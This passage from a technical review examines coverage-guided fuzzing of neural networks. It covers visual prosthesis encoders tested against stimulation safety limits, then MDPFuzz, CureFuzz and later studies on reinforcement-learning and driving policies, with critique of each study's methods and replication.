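Corso and colleagues also describe dispersion, the largest distance from any point in the range to its nearest test. For tests at 120 and 350 µA on a range of 0 to 500 µA, the dispersion is 150 µA, the distance from 350 µA to the top of the range. Dispersion is easy to interpret for one setting but hard to compute in many dimensions.

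### Pairs of settings and archives of the worst cases

Combinatorial coverage falls between separate bins and a joint grid. It counts combinations of t values, and *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) notes that continuous values must first be divided into a finite set. With t = 2 and K = 10, the retinal encoder has 227,475 pairs of outputs and about 22.7 million cells, which is small enough to store easily. With t = 3, it has about 51 billion cells.

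There are two ways to turn the cells into a score. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018), which applies the idea to neurons, defines sparse coverage as the share of combinations whose cells are all filled, and dense coverage as the share of individual cells that are filled. In its example, the tests fill every cell for four of six pairs of neurons and half the cells for the other two, so sparse coverage is 67% and dense coverage is 83%. Only dense coverage would suit a fuzzer's rule for keeping tests, because sparse coverage doesn't rise until a test fills the last empty cell of a pair.

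The case for small combinations comes from ordinary software. According to *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), testing combinations of two to four inputs can find more than 90% of failures in real programs. That figure may not hold for an implant, where a violation of the total current limit can depend on 90 electrodes. Testers of ordinary software can also set the inputs to any combination, whereas the prosthesis fuzzer has to find an image that makes the encoder produce the combination. And with 22.7 million cells, nearly every early test would reach a new one, so the fuzzer would discard very few tests.

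Quality-diversity algorithms instead use a small grid and keep the best example found for each cell. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced a simple version called MAP-Elites. The user chooses a score to maximise and a few features that define the grid. A new candidate enters the grid if its cell is empty or it scores higher than the current occupant.

For the prosthesis, the features might be total current and average phase length, and the score might be the highest charge proportion on any electrode. Ten bins for each feature give 100 cells. The fourth test in the example, whose charge is 38% over the limit, would replace the third if they fell in the same cell. The archive would keep the worst charge violation found for each type of stimulus, which is more useful to a designer than a long list of near-copies.

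*Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) uses this approach to test a fixed walking controller, with terrains in place of images. The main difficulty is choosing the features. *Path Towards Multilevel Evolution of Robots* (2020) warns that the size of the grid determines how much searching is needed, so users should remove unnecessary or overlapping features. An archive built on total current and phase length could also miss a failure that depends on which part of the retina receives the current.

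### Searching directly for the smallest margin

If the aim is to break a limit, a tester could drop coverage and search for the output closest to breaking one. Engineers who test control systems call this falsification. For an encoder, define the margin of an image x as

m(x) = 1 − max α(M(x))/c,

where the maximum is over all the violation proportions. The margin is positive for a safe output and negative for a violation, and the search tries to make it as small as possible. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large values can dominate such a search. Dividing by the limits largely prevents this.

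In its simplest form, the search keeps a test only if its margin is smaller than any before. The table compares this rule with the others on the four example tests:

| Test | Margin | VO-KMOC | VO-KMVP | Distance, L = 0.4 | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| 2 | 0.40 | keep | discard | keep | discard |
| 3 | −0.23 | discard | keep | keep | keep |
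| 4 | −0.38 | discard | discard | discard | keep |

Only the margin search keeps test 4, the worst violation. It discards test 2, the first test with a long phase, although altering that image might have been the easiest way to reach test 3. This is the usual weakness of falsification, which can get stuck in a local minimum where every small change makes the margin larger. The search can also spend the whole campaign on the limit that is easiest to break.

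Some of the algorithms that Corso and colleagues survey address this problem by alternating between a broad search for promising regions and a local search within them. Another calculates a separate margin for each variable and decides at every step which margin to reduce. A tester can also add a coverage term to the quantity being minimised. Sheikhi and Bak likewise recommend combining falsification with coverage-guided testing.

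A small change would let the prosthesis fuzzer combine them. It would keep any mutant that filled an empty VO-KMVP bin or raised any of the 452 violation proportions at least 5% above that proportion's previous record. This rule would keep all four example tests, including test 2, because A's charge proportion rises from 0.22 to 0.42 in that test. It would also track severity beyond the highest bin. The drawback is a larger pool. A proportion that climbs from 0.2 to 2 in the smallest permitted steps would set 47 records, whereas ten VO-KMVP bins allow at most ten new seeds.

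## What fuzzing found in visual prosthesis encoders

The four example tests show how the rules differ, but finding out which rule works best requires campaigns on trained encoders. Downing and colleagues compared eleven coverage measures: five neuron measures and six of their own. They also ran four strategies with no coverage signal, a comparison missing from Vekariya and colleagues' classifier experiments. The best output measures clearly beat unguided testing on the retinal encoder, but on the cortical encoder they did little better than a fuzzer that kept every mutant.

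### How the campaigns ran

The retinal encoder comes from *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Deep Stimulus Encoding in Visual Prostheses* (2023), which evaluated it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Besides the image, the encoder takes 13 numbers that describe the user, including the position of the implant. The cortical encoder comes from *Towards biologically plausible phosphene simulation* (2024), whose experiment with a 60-electrode array used white characters on a black background. ImageNet photographs are therefore very different from the images either encoder was built around.

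The unguided strategies were keeping no mutants, keeping every mutant, using random images, and running a local search, which makes many small changes to the seed with the most violations.

Downing and colleagues gave each strategy roughly the same running time. They timed one test under each coverage measure and set the number of tests to match, so a measure that took twice as long per test got half as many. They averaged the results over the six seed sets and three simulated users.

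### Scoring a list of violations

The number of violations can be misleading, because a fuzzer can produce a thousand with the same cause by shifting or blurring one violating picture. Downing and colleagues therefore also measured how varied the violations were, in two ways.

Geometric diversity measures the variety of the images. It comes from Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. The classifier VGG-16, trained on ImageNet, turns each violating image into a list of features, and these lists form the rows of a matrix A. The score is

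GD = det(A Aᵀ),

which is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the rows. For two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the score is 1. If the second image is instead (0.9, 0.1), nearly a copy of the first, the score falls to 0.01, and an exact duplicate makes it 0.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested the measure with five classifiers and four image collections. They grouped similar misclassified images together and counted each group as one fault. Sets of images with higher geometric diversity tended to contain more faults, whereas neuron-based coverage did not correlate with faults. This is decent support for using the measure on classifiers, but none of the models tested had continuous outputs.

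The determinant is also extremely sensitive to the scale of the features. With 200 images, shrinking every feature by 1% multiplies the score by 0.99⁴⁰⁰, which leaves about 2% of it. Aghababaeyan and colleagues take the logarithm to keep the numbers manageable. Downing and colleagues do not mention a logarithm in their article. Without one, rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 would probably put one strategy near 1 and most of the others near 0.

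The other measure, violation-space diversity, looks at the electrodes. For every violating test, it lists three numbers per electrode: how far the pulse exceeds its period, how far the charge exceeds its limit, and the current. The first two are proportions above the limit, and are zero if the electrode is safe. The retinal encoder therefore has 675 numbers per test. If σⱼ is the standard deviation of the j-th number across the tests, the score is

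√(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ₆₇₅²).

Suppose that two tests both overcharge electrode A by 40% and are otherwise identical. Every standard deviation is zero, and so is the score. If one test overcharges A by 40% and the other overcharges B by 40%, the two charge terms alone give about 0.28. (The formula that Downing and colleagues printed omits the square inside the standard deviation. Read literally, it would always give zero, because deviations from a mean cancel out.)

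Violations of the two array-wide limits affect this score only through the currents. The score can also be high when severity varies widely on one electrode, even if the violations are not spread across the array. Downing and colleagues normalise the numbers first, which may reduce this effect, but they do not explain how.

Longer lists of violations would distort both measures, so the researchers computed each on five random samples of 200 violations and took the average. They then combined the two kinds of diversity, rescaled the result and the violation count to a 0–1 range across the strategies, and averaged these two values. The final score is relative to the other strategies compared, so a score of 0.5 does not mean half as many violations as a score of 1.

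### Guided and unguided testing

VO-KMVP and VO-KMOC ranked highest on both encoders. Downing and colleagues then checked the ranking by lowering the charge limit, the total current limit and the electrode limit by 10%, one at a time, because some patients may tolerate less stimulation than others. The ranking stayed the same. These are the lowest and highest scores from the three checks, which covered only the leading strategies of each type:

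| Strategy | Retinal encoder | Cortical encoder |
|---|---|---|
| VO-KMVP | 0.93–0.98 | 0.92–0.94 |
| VO-KMOC | 0.81–0.83 | 0.93–1.01 |
| VO-KMVP-V | 0.58–0.62 | not reported |
| Random images | 0.49–0.50 | not reported |
| Keep every mutant | not reported | 0.90–0.93 |
| Neuron coverage | 0.32 | 0.40–0.41 |

(The article's caption labels the cortical scores as retinal, but the surrounding text makes clear that they are cortical. Scores can exceed 1 because the lower limits produce more violations than the original ones, which set the scale.)

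On the retinal encoder, VO-KMVP scored almost twice as high as random images, the best unguided strategy for that encoder. This is the study's clearest evidence that coverage guidance helps.

The cortical results are much less favourable. VO-KMVP beat the strategy of keeping every mutant by only 0.01 to 0.04, and VO-KMOC beat it by 0.02 to 0.09. A tester could get nearly the same result without measuring coverage, by keeping every mutant and letting alterations accumulate.

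The cortical limits may be easier to break. Any picture that switches on more than half of the electrodes is a violation, and brightening an image a few times may be enough to cause one. But an impossible retinal pulse requires a high frequency and a long phase on the same electrode. If this explanation is right, guidance helps more with finding failures that depend on a combination of settings.

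Neuron coverage did badly on both encoders. The simplest of the five neuron measures did best, but on each encoder at least one strategy with no coverage signal beat it. This agrees with the earlier evidence from classifiers.

Averaging violation and diversity scores can give a repetitive strategy a high overall score, as happened with local search. Downing and colleagues left local search out of their charts as an outlier but gave its numbers. On the cortical encoder, it scored 2.80 for violations and −0.94 for diversity. Averaging these as for the other strategies gives 0.93, about level with VO-KMVP. On the retinal encoder, the same calculation gives 0.41, still higher than neuron coverage's score. The diversity measures should penalise such a repetitive strategy, but local search found so many violations that its average remained high. Requiring a minimum level of diversity, or counting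 groups of similar violations, would be safer than averaging.

### What ordinary test images missed

Downing and colleagues also ran each encoder on the unaltered images in its ordinary test set. None of the retinal encoder's 10,000 test images produced an impossible pulse, but fuzzing found such pulses. A developer who relied on the test set could easily have concluded that the encoder never produced them.

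The ordinary images also produced fewer violations in total. That difference is not very informative, and it matters less than the missing type of violation, because the test set has only 10,000 images while a fuzzer can keep making new ones.

Still, the result may be due as much to the choice of pictures as to fuzzing. The 10,000 images were probably handwritten digits, since the 2023 paper evaluated the encoder on MNIST, whose standard test set contains 10,000 images. Half of the fuzzing campaigns, however, started from photographs. Downing and colleagues link the impossible pulses to images unlike the training data, but they average the results from digits and photographs together. They could easily have separated the two explanations by running 10,000 unaltered photographs through the encoder. If some had produced impossible pulses, a better test set would have exposed the fault without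 fuzzing.

On the retinal encoder, the violating images from four strategies, including VO-KMOC, had higher geometric diversity than those from ordinary testing, but VO-KMVP was not one of the four. VO-KMVP therefore seems to have ranked first because of how many violations it found and how widely they were spread over the electrodes, rather than because its images were unusually varied.

### Comparing nine encoders

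Testers can also hold the fuzzer fixed and compare encoders. Downing and colleagues used VO-KMVP to test six retinal encoders and three cortical ones under identical conditions. The retinal encoders were the original, a retrained baseline and four variants of that baseline. The validation loss in this table measures the error in the predicted percept on held-out images, so lower is better:

| Retinal encoder | Validation loss | Violations found |
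|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0500 | more than 500,000 impossible pulses and charge violations combined |
| Retrained baseline, with more training data | 0.0625 | the reference for the rows below |
| Penalty on long pulses | 0.0703 | fewer charge violations, more total current violations |
| Penalty on high frequencies | 0.0537 | fewer overall |
| Both penalties | 0.0592 | fewer impossible pulses, more charge violations |
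| Frequency clipping | 0.0628 | largest drop in impossible pulses |

The original encoder had the lowest loss and by far the most violations. Downing and colleagues left it out of their chart because its bar would have dwarfed the others. Its loss appears to come from the 2023 paper, so it may not be strictly comparable with the rest. The violation total is also hard to convert to a rate, because the number of tests is given in the code repository, not the article, and an image that breaks both limits may count twice.

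Frequency clipping helps meet the timing limit by giving each pulse a minimum amount of time. If it caps the rate at 200 pulses per second, for example, every pulse has at least 5 ms, and only phases longer than 2.5 ms can fail to fit. But clipping doesn't limit the charge in a phase.

The penalty on long pulses reduced charge violations but increased total current violations, so a designer who tracked only the charge limit would have judged the change a success. The encoder may have compensated for shorter pulses by raising the current to keep the phosphenes bright, although Downing and colleagues did not test this explanation.

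The frequency penalty lowered both the loss and the number of violations compared with the baseline, so improving safety did not always reduce picture quality. Across the baseline and its four variants, encoders with lower loss tended to have fewer total current violations but more charge violations. Five related encoders are too few to establish a general trend, but they show that developers can't rely on validation loss instead of checking the limits.

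Downing and colleagues credit these variants to Schoinas, Rastogi and colleagues' *Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants* (2025), but that paper describes a single encoder with none of the penalties. Anyone who wants to repeat the comparison will need the fuzzing study's code.

The cortical encoders had more charge and active-electrode violations than the retinal ones, but fewer total current violations. Training for one variant of the basic encoder penalised activating neighbouring electrodes together. The other, the coactivation variant, learned with a forward model in which current leaks between active electrodes. Both variants had fewer active-electrode violations than the basic encoder, but neither eliminated them. Their validation losses were higher, at 0.083 and 0.088, compared with 0.074 for the basic encoder.

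In the article's discussion of the coactivation variant, Downing and colleagues write that models with interaction terms "tended to amplify unsafe amplitudes", but the only change they describe in the results is an improvement. The leakage formula in *Towards biologically plausible phosphene simulation* may reconcile the two. It gives an active electrode an extra 1/(1 + 100d²) of the current of each active neighbour at a distance of d millimetres, which is about 6% at the array's spacing of 0.4 mm. The encoder learned to exploit this by activating more neighbouring electrodes together than the basic version did. It could therefore have used fewer electrodes overall while concentrating strong currents in clusters. A breakdown of charge violations by encoder would help to test this, but the written results do not discuss them for this variant.

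*End-to-end learning of safe stimulation parameters for cortical neuroprosthetic vision* (2025) trains an encoder to satisfy safety constraints. Downing and colleagues argue that such encoders still need testing, because lower average current does not rule out violations on unfamiliar images.

### How far the outputs exceeded the limits

A count of violations treats a current 1% over its limit the same as one at twice its limit. Downing and colleagues sorted the violations for one simulated user of the basic cortical encoder into three classes: marginal (up to 5% over the limit), moderate (5% to 30%), and catastrophic (more than 30%). These boundaries are illustrative, since nobody knows at what excess the clinical effects change.

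For total current and the number of active electrodes, severe violations were rarer than mild ones. Charge violations, however, were most often at the highest level the encoder allows, 21.76 nC. That is only about 7% above the safety limit, so no fuzzer could have found a charge violation in this encoder that was more than moderate.

The cap probably comes from a different judgement about what is safe. *Towards biologically plausible phosphene simulation* gives 0 to 128 µA as the safe range of current and uses a phase length of 170 µs in one of its main simulations. Multiplying 128 µA by 170 µs gives exactly 21.76 nC. At the same phase length, the fuzzing study's limit of 20.4 nC corresponds to 120 µA. If so, every charge violation in the cortical encoder is a current between 120 and 128 µA, which is unsafe under the fuzzing study's limit but within the simulation paper's safe range. The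 large number of charge violations would then mostly reflect how often the encoder turned an electrode up to full strength.

Violations of the array-wide limits can be much worse. With all 60 electrodes at 128 µA, the total current would be 7.68 mA, more than twice the 3.6 mA limit, and twice as many electrodes would be active as allowed. In a safety review, these violations deserve attention before the charge violations, even if there are fewer of them.

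### Weaknesses of the study

Every result comes from one research group. Two of its members, Granley and Beyeler, helped create the retinal encoder, so they had little reason to exaggerate its faults. The comparison between coverage measures is more open to bias because the winning measures were the group's own. It would have been fairer if the group had also tuned the neuron measures in pilot runs.

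The score's design also favours the winning measures. VO-KMOC favours new currents and VO-KMVP favours new violation proportions, and the score includes violation-space diversity, which rises when either the currents or the excesses vary. Rewarding varied violations is reasonable because testers want them, but violation-space diversity is not an independent check on the measures. The violation count and geometric diversity are more independent, and separate results for all three would have been more convincing than a single score.

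It is also hard to judge how much of each gap is due to chance, because Downing and colleagues show error bars for only the top three strategies on each encoder, based on six seed sets, and none for the scores with lowered limits. The twofold lead over random images on the retina is probably real, but the lead of 0.01 to 0.04 on the cortex could easily disappear with six different seed sets.

The study also did not compare coverage-guided fuzzing with a strong alternative, such as a direct search for the output with the smallest safety margin, which would be a natural choice for finding severe violations. The results therefore support output coverage over neuron coverage and, on the retina, over unguided testing, but they do not show whether coverage is the best guide available.

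The fuzzer altered only the images, but the retinal encoder also depends on settings that describe the user, and these can be wrong in practice. Schoinas and colleagues tested a similar encoder on 17 sighted people who viewed simulated phosphenes, and introduced errors of up to 300% in the assumed stimulation thresholds. Without corrective feedback from the participants, the encoder sometimes produced overexposed phosphenes. Overexposed phosphenes do not necessarily violate a safety limit, but the result is a good reason to fuzz the user settings as well as the images.

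All of the users were simulated, and no current passed through an electrode. UC Santa Barbara's *AI helps bionic eye research*, from August 2026, illustrates what a simulation can leave out. It describes work with a blind man whose recorded brain activity predicted what he saw better than the stimulation settings alone did. This finding is about perception rather than injury, but it is a reason not to treat the encoder's output as a full description of what happens in the tissue.

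Downing and colleagues added some of the most useful evidence after their December 2025 preprint. Only the journal version has a comparison with ordinary test images, scores with lowered limits and severity classes.

### Follow-up work in 2026

No other group appears to have published a replication as of early December 2026. The code is public, so a replication could start by repeating the cortical comparison with more seed sets.

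The study has already influenced the case for a different kind of encoder. Konermann, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Stimulus Encoding for Retinal Implants via Sparse Projected Gradient Descent*, cite it when they warn that learned encoders may handle unfamiliar images poorly. Their alternative has no trained network. For each image x, it searches for the stimulus s that minimises

‖Ps − x‖²,

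where the matrix P approximates the phosphenes that each electrode produces. After every step, the program moves any current outside its permitted range back to the nearest bound. On a simulated 15 × 15 array, the method took about 7 ms to match the picture quality of ordinary downsampling for one simulated patient, and it improved further with more steps.

The bounds prevent excessive current on any single electrode, whatever the image. But Konermann and colleagues do not bound the total current or the number of active electrodes. With 225 electrodes and the fuzzing study's total limit of 6 mA, each electrode's maximum would have to be below 27 µA to guarantee a safe total. Even then, a bright picture could activate more than 100 electrodes. Konermann and colleagues did not fuzz their encoder, so how often it would break these array-wide limits is unknown.

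## Fuzzing controllers that act over time

Whether a bad steering value matters depends on what the car does next, so testers have to set up a scene, let the policy drive in a simulator, and judge the whole run.

The run is a trajectory of states, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Each state describes the simulated scene at one moment, including where every vehicle is. At step t, the policy receives an observation of the scene, such as a camera image, and returns an action aₜ. The simulator then computes the next state:

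sₜ₊₁ = Sim(sₜ, aₜ).

The tester usually chooses only the starting scene, s₀. The prosthesis fuzzer can alter any photograph, but altering one frame in the middle of a drive could make a truck jump sideways between two images. Pang and colleagues' MDPFuzz therefore alters only the starting scene and lets the simulator produce everything after it. This avoids some of the unnatural images that pixel alterations create, such as a rotated street with black corners, but the images are only as realistic as the simulator's graphics.

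A small error can grow because each action affects the next image. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and pointing one degree off course drifts about 17 cm sideways every second, or a metre in six seconds if nothing corrects it. As it drifts, its camera shows the road from positions that may be rare in the training data, so the next steering value may be worse.

But a policy can also recover from large errors. Pang and colleagues ran a driving model from 1,000 random starting scenes, for 100 frames each, and forced the steering fully left or fully right in randomly chosen frames:

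| Frames with forced steering | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 11.5% |

Comparing steering values frame by frame would have flagged all of these drives, though most ended safely. Real faults may be more dangerous than the experiment suggests, because random errors to the left and right partly cancel, whereas a model that misreads one kind of road marking may steer the wrong way for many frames in a row.

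Simulation also makes each test slow. In VLATest, Wang and colleagues' robot-arm tests took about 20 seconds each on average. The fastest batch fuzzer could run about 10,000 images through a classifier in that time. A fuzzer that can run so few tests gains more from choosing them well.

### How MDPFuzz chooses its tests

MDPFuzz takes its name from the Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. It also relies on a reward, a score that the simulator gives at every step for good behaviour. The fuzzer needs no access to the policy's internals. It works as follows:

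1. Fill the pool. The fuzzer draws random starting states, runs the policy from each, and records the trajectory and the total reward r.
2. Measure sensitivity. It shifts each start very slightly and runs the policy again. The sensitivity e is the difference between the two rewards, ignoring the sign.
3. Pick a seed. Seed i has probability eᵢ/Σe, so three seeds with sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1 have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.
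4. Alter the seed and run the policy. If the run ends in a crash, the fuzzer records the start and returns to step 3.
5. Otherwise, keep the altered start if it earned a lower reward than its parent or if its trajectory is unfamiliar. Measure the sensitivity of any start that joins the pool, then return to step 3.

Sensitive seeds are promising because a small change to the start makes a large difference to the outcome. Coverage enters only in step 5, where the fuzzer measures how familiar a trajectory is:

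d = p(s₀) × p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀) × p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁) × …

Here p(s) estimates how densely earlier trajectories are packed around a state s, and p(s, s′) does the same for two consecutive states. Each fraction measures how usual the next state is, given the current one. The fuzzer estimates these densities with two Gaussian mixture models, one for single states and one for pairs. Each model represents its data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters, ten by default. A trajectory counts as unfamiliar if d is below a threshold τ, normally 0.01.

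Unlike output coverage for single images, d has no fixed scale. The product of 100 fractions is about 13,800 if each is 1.1, but less than 0.00003 if each is 0.9. If the state is a single position, recording it in centimetres instead of metres also changes d, because it divides every fraction by 100. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) found that most values of d were close to zero or infinity. Changing τ from 0.01 to 0.1 or 1 made little difference to the number of faults found.

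Pang and colleagues tested five models on four tasks, and most of these models never see an image. He, Yang and colleagues (2024), who reused the tasks in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, describe what each policy receives:

| Task | What the policy receives | What the fuzzer alters | What counts as a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, a driving simulator | camera image and speed | positions and angles of the vehicles | a collision |
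| ACAS Xu, which keeps aircraft apart | positions and speeds of the aircraft | their starting positions and speeds | a collision |
| Coop Navi, where agents move to landmarks | positions of agents and landmarks | the agents' starting positions | agents collide |
| BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot | 24 numbers, including joint angles and distance readings | the sequence of ground types | a fall |

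Of the five models tested, only the CARLA drivers are image-to-action systems. MDPFuzz found 598 crashes across all five models in 12-hour campaigns. Pang and colleagues reported that it found more crashes with the density measure than without it.

### The replication

Mazouni and Gotlieb set out to check that last claim and found serious bugs in the released code. In Coop Navi, the program stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy. The simulation then overwrote the state as it ran, so the pool filled with the final states of old runs. In BipedalWalker, about 20% of the mutations changed nothing.

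The version without coverage, which the original study had used for comparison, was missing for three of the four tasks. Where it existed, it still computed the densities and then ignored them. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original experiments ran this way. If so, the comparison was unfair, because both versions had the same number of hours and the one without coverage wasted some of them.

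They repaired the code and repeated the campaigns. The version without coverage now found more faults on three of the four tasks, all except CARLA.

They then rewrote the fuzzer from the published description and added three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and driving a taxi around a grid. This time every method got 5,000 tests, however long they took, so a coverage measure's speed did not affect the comparison. The version without coverage still found at least as many faults on all seven tasks. It found 33% more on CARLA and 175% more on ACAS Xu, though its ACAS Xu results varied widely between runs. They also tried twenty combinations of settings for the density measure, and none produced a clear improvement.

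Measuring coverage also more than doubled the length of the campaign on every task except CARLA, so the fuzzer spent longer computing densities than testing the policy. On CARLA, each simulation is so slow that the extra computation hardly matters.

The two CARLA results conflict, possibly because the original code differed from the published method. It capped each fraction in d at 1 and updated the mixture models with only part of each trajectory. The conflict could also be due to chance, since both results come from only three repetitions. CARLA is the only one of the seven tasks with a camera, so the case against density coverage is strong for policies that receive state values and weaker for those that receive images.

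In the replication, MDPFuzz beat random testing on six of the seven tasks, with or without coverage. The rest of its method, picking sensitive seeds and keeping starting states that led to lower rewards, therefore does seem to help.

Lunar Lander, the spacecraft task, was the exception, because random testing did as well as either fuzzer. The fuzzer could change only the two components of the initial push on the craft, and the policy failed from about 0.5% of starts. Mazouni and Gotlieb ran the policy from four million evenly spaced starts and found that the failures were clustered, so a fuzzer that altered a start near a cluster should have done better than chance. They had first suspected that the failures were spread evenly, which would have left a fuzzer no pattern to follow.

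At a failure rate of 0.5%, though, 5,000 random tests produce only about 25 failures, too few to show a modest advantage clearly. Lunar Lander had the lowest failure rate of the seven tasks, so its policy is the closest to one that someone might deploy. The Lunar Lander experiment would be worth repeating with many more tests.

### Curiosity instead of density

CureFuzz, the fuzzer that He and colleagues built, measures unfamiliarity more cheaply. It uses two small neural networks with the same structure. The first has random weights that never change. The fuzzer trains the second to reproduce the first one's output on every state that the tests reach. The error for a state s is

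E(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖²,

where T is the fixed network and P is the trained one. Where the tests have often been, P has had plenty of practice and the error is small. A large error means that the state is new. CureFuzz averages the error over the trajectory and keeps a start if this average passes a threshold or if the reward is lower than the parent's. It also favours seeds with a high average error when it chooses what to alter next.

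He and colleagues ran 12-hour campaigns, five times each, and also tested CureFuzz with the curiosity measure removed. These are the average numbers of crashes:

| Policy | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz without curiosity | CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, trained by trial and error | 120 | 46 | 295 |
| CARLA, trained to imitate an expert | 86 | 53 | 181 |
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 46 | 268 |
| Coop Navi | 52 | 29 | 85 |
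| BipedalWalker | 126 | 367 | 658 |

Curiosity raised the count for every policy, more than sixfold for the first CARLA driver. This is good evidence for rewarding novelty, and unlike most of the replication, it includes policies that take images as input.

But the study had no random-testing baseline, and it took its version of MDPFuzz from the released code, in which Mazouni and Gotlieb later reported the bugs. The middle column is also puzzling, because CureFuzz without curiosity did worse than full MDPFuzz for four of the five policies. It resembles MDPFuzz without coverage, which did better than full MDPFuzz in the replication. Perhaps the rest of CureFuzz works badly without curiosity, in which case the table overstates what curiosity adds.

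### Five fuzzers and random testing

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, July 2026) is a larger comparison of CureFuzz, an updated MDPFuzz, three other fuzzers and random testing. Kang and colleagues gave each method 12 hours on the same hardware and repeated every campaign five times. They used CARLA, BipedalWalker and MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The BipedalWalker and MountainCar policies work from state values, but Kang and colleagues do not specify whether their CARLA driver sees camera images.

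The other three fuzzers all favour novelty. QDFuzz keeps an archive of different behaviours, much like MAP-Elites. G-Model trains a generative model to propose unusual starting conditions. SeqDivFuzz cuts a run short if its trajectory resembles earlier ones.

Fuzzers can produce scenes that no driver could survive, such as one that begins a metre from an oncoming truck. Kang and colleagues filtered these out with a second policy, trained separately and chosen for its low failure rate. They counted a crash only if the second policy completed the task from the same start, which showed that the crash was avoidable. They discarded starts where both policies failed, even though a better driver might have succeeded, so the check misses faults that the two policies share. It appears to have removed few random crashes on CARLA, where the tested policy's failure rate was 7.2% before the check and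 6.6% of random tests produced a valid crash. It may have removed a larger share of the harder starts that the fuzzers found.

The table gives the average number of valid crashes. The last column counts groups of similar crash trajectories on CARLA:

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA | Types of crash on CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 2.0 |
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 6.2 |
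| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 8.4 |

The winner, the updated version of MDPFuzz, almost certainly does not use coverage. Kang and colleagues don't say so directly, but they explain that they chose this version because the replication had found that simpler rules worked better than coverage-guided ones. They also say it needs less computation than methods that calculate coverage. The 2026 result for "MDPFuzz" is therefore evidence for guiding the search by sensitivity and reward, but not by the density measure that distinguished the original.

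Kang and colleagues credit the updated MDPFuzz's win largely to speed. Speed may explain its lead over the slower fuzzers, but it can't explain its lead over random testing, which ran more tests on all three tasks. On BipedalWalker, random testing ran about 445,000 tests, of which 1.8% crashed. The updated MDPFuzz ran about 359,000, of which 3.3% crashed, so it won there by choosing better starts. On MountainCar, better starts barely made up for running fewer tests, and its lead was only 2%.

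The CARLA lead is less certain. The updated MDPFuzz's crash count had a standard deviation of about 160, or 55% of its average, and five runs are too few to average out that much variation. The count for random testing varied by less than 5%.

The count of "unique" crashes can also include near-duplicates. Two crashes count separately if they differ in either the starting seed or the trajectory, so a slightly altered start that leads to nearly the same fall can add to the total. The last column helps correct for this by counting types of crash. The updated MDPFuzz found the most crashes on CARLA but only two types, against about six for random testing. Two is probably the minimum, because the method for choosing the number of groups has to compare at least two. On BipedalWalker its crashes were much more varied, with 13 types against random testing's 16.

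CureFuzz found fewer crashes than random testing on all three tasks, in sharp contrast to the results of its own study. A limit on how long it uses each seed may be part of the reason. On BipedalWalker, it started with 1,000 seeds and found exactly 1,000 crashes in all five runs, so it may well retire each seed after its first crash. However, its CARLA crashes came from the most varied starting scenes, with 12 groups compared with 2 for random testing. Searching for novelty seems to be better at producing variety than large numbers of crashes.

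The fuzzers also rarely found crashes from the same seeds, so a tester with 12 hours might learn more by splitting the time between the updated MDPFuzz and a fuzzer that rewards novelty than by running only the winner.

### Coverage of the road

Vehicle fuzzers can use a simpler measure, trajectory coverage, which can be read off a map. *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing* (2021) divides the driving area into 1 m × 1 m blocks. The fuzzer moves the surrounding vehicles, runs the drive, and marks every block that the tested car enters. It keeps the altered scene only if the car reached a block that no earlier drive had reached. The rule for keeping a test is the same as in the prosthesis fuzzer.

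The fuzzer covered more of the area than a random fuzzer or an earlier driving fuzzer, AV-Fuzzer. It was built to increase this coverage, so the result is weak evidence that it finds more faults. Trajectory coverage also ignores speed, timing and other traffic. A car that brakes late and hits the vehicle in front may add no coverage, because it may stay within blocks it has already crossed safely, while a harmless swerve onto an empty verge counts as new coverage.

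A tester can instead measure where the failures happen. Sheikhi, Kim and colleagues did this for simulated racing cars in *Coverage-Guided Fuzz Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems*. They scored each set of crashes by how widely it was spread around the track, using the overlapping bell curves that Sheikhi and Bak later used in Coverage Explorer. Their fuzzer, CPSFuzz, changes the cars' speeds during the race rather than the starting scene, and concentrates these changes on the stretch of track with the fewest crashes so far. The controllers take sensed state values as input.

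Over the same amount of simulated time, the median results were:

| Fuzzer | Tests | Share that crashed | Spread score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPSFuzz | 361 | 47% | 21.1 |
| Random | 499 | 84% | 16.3 |
| Hypothesis, a general testing tool | 562 | 90% | 13.5 |
| Atheris, guided by code coverage | 635 | 44% | 3.3 |

Random testing caused about 420 crashes and CPSFuzz about 170, but CPSFuzz's crashes covered more of the track. Atheris, which works on the same principle as AFL, found crashes only in the first 15% of the lap. Its small changes to bits and bytes rarely altered the race in a useful way.

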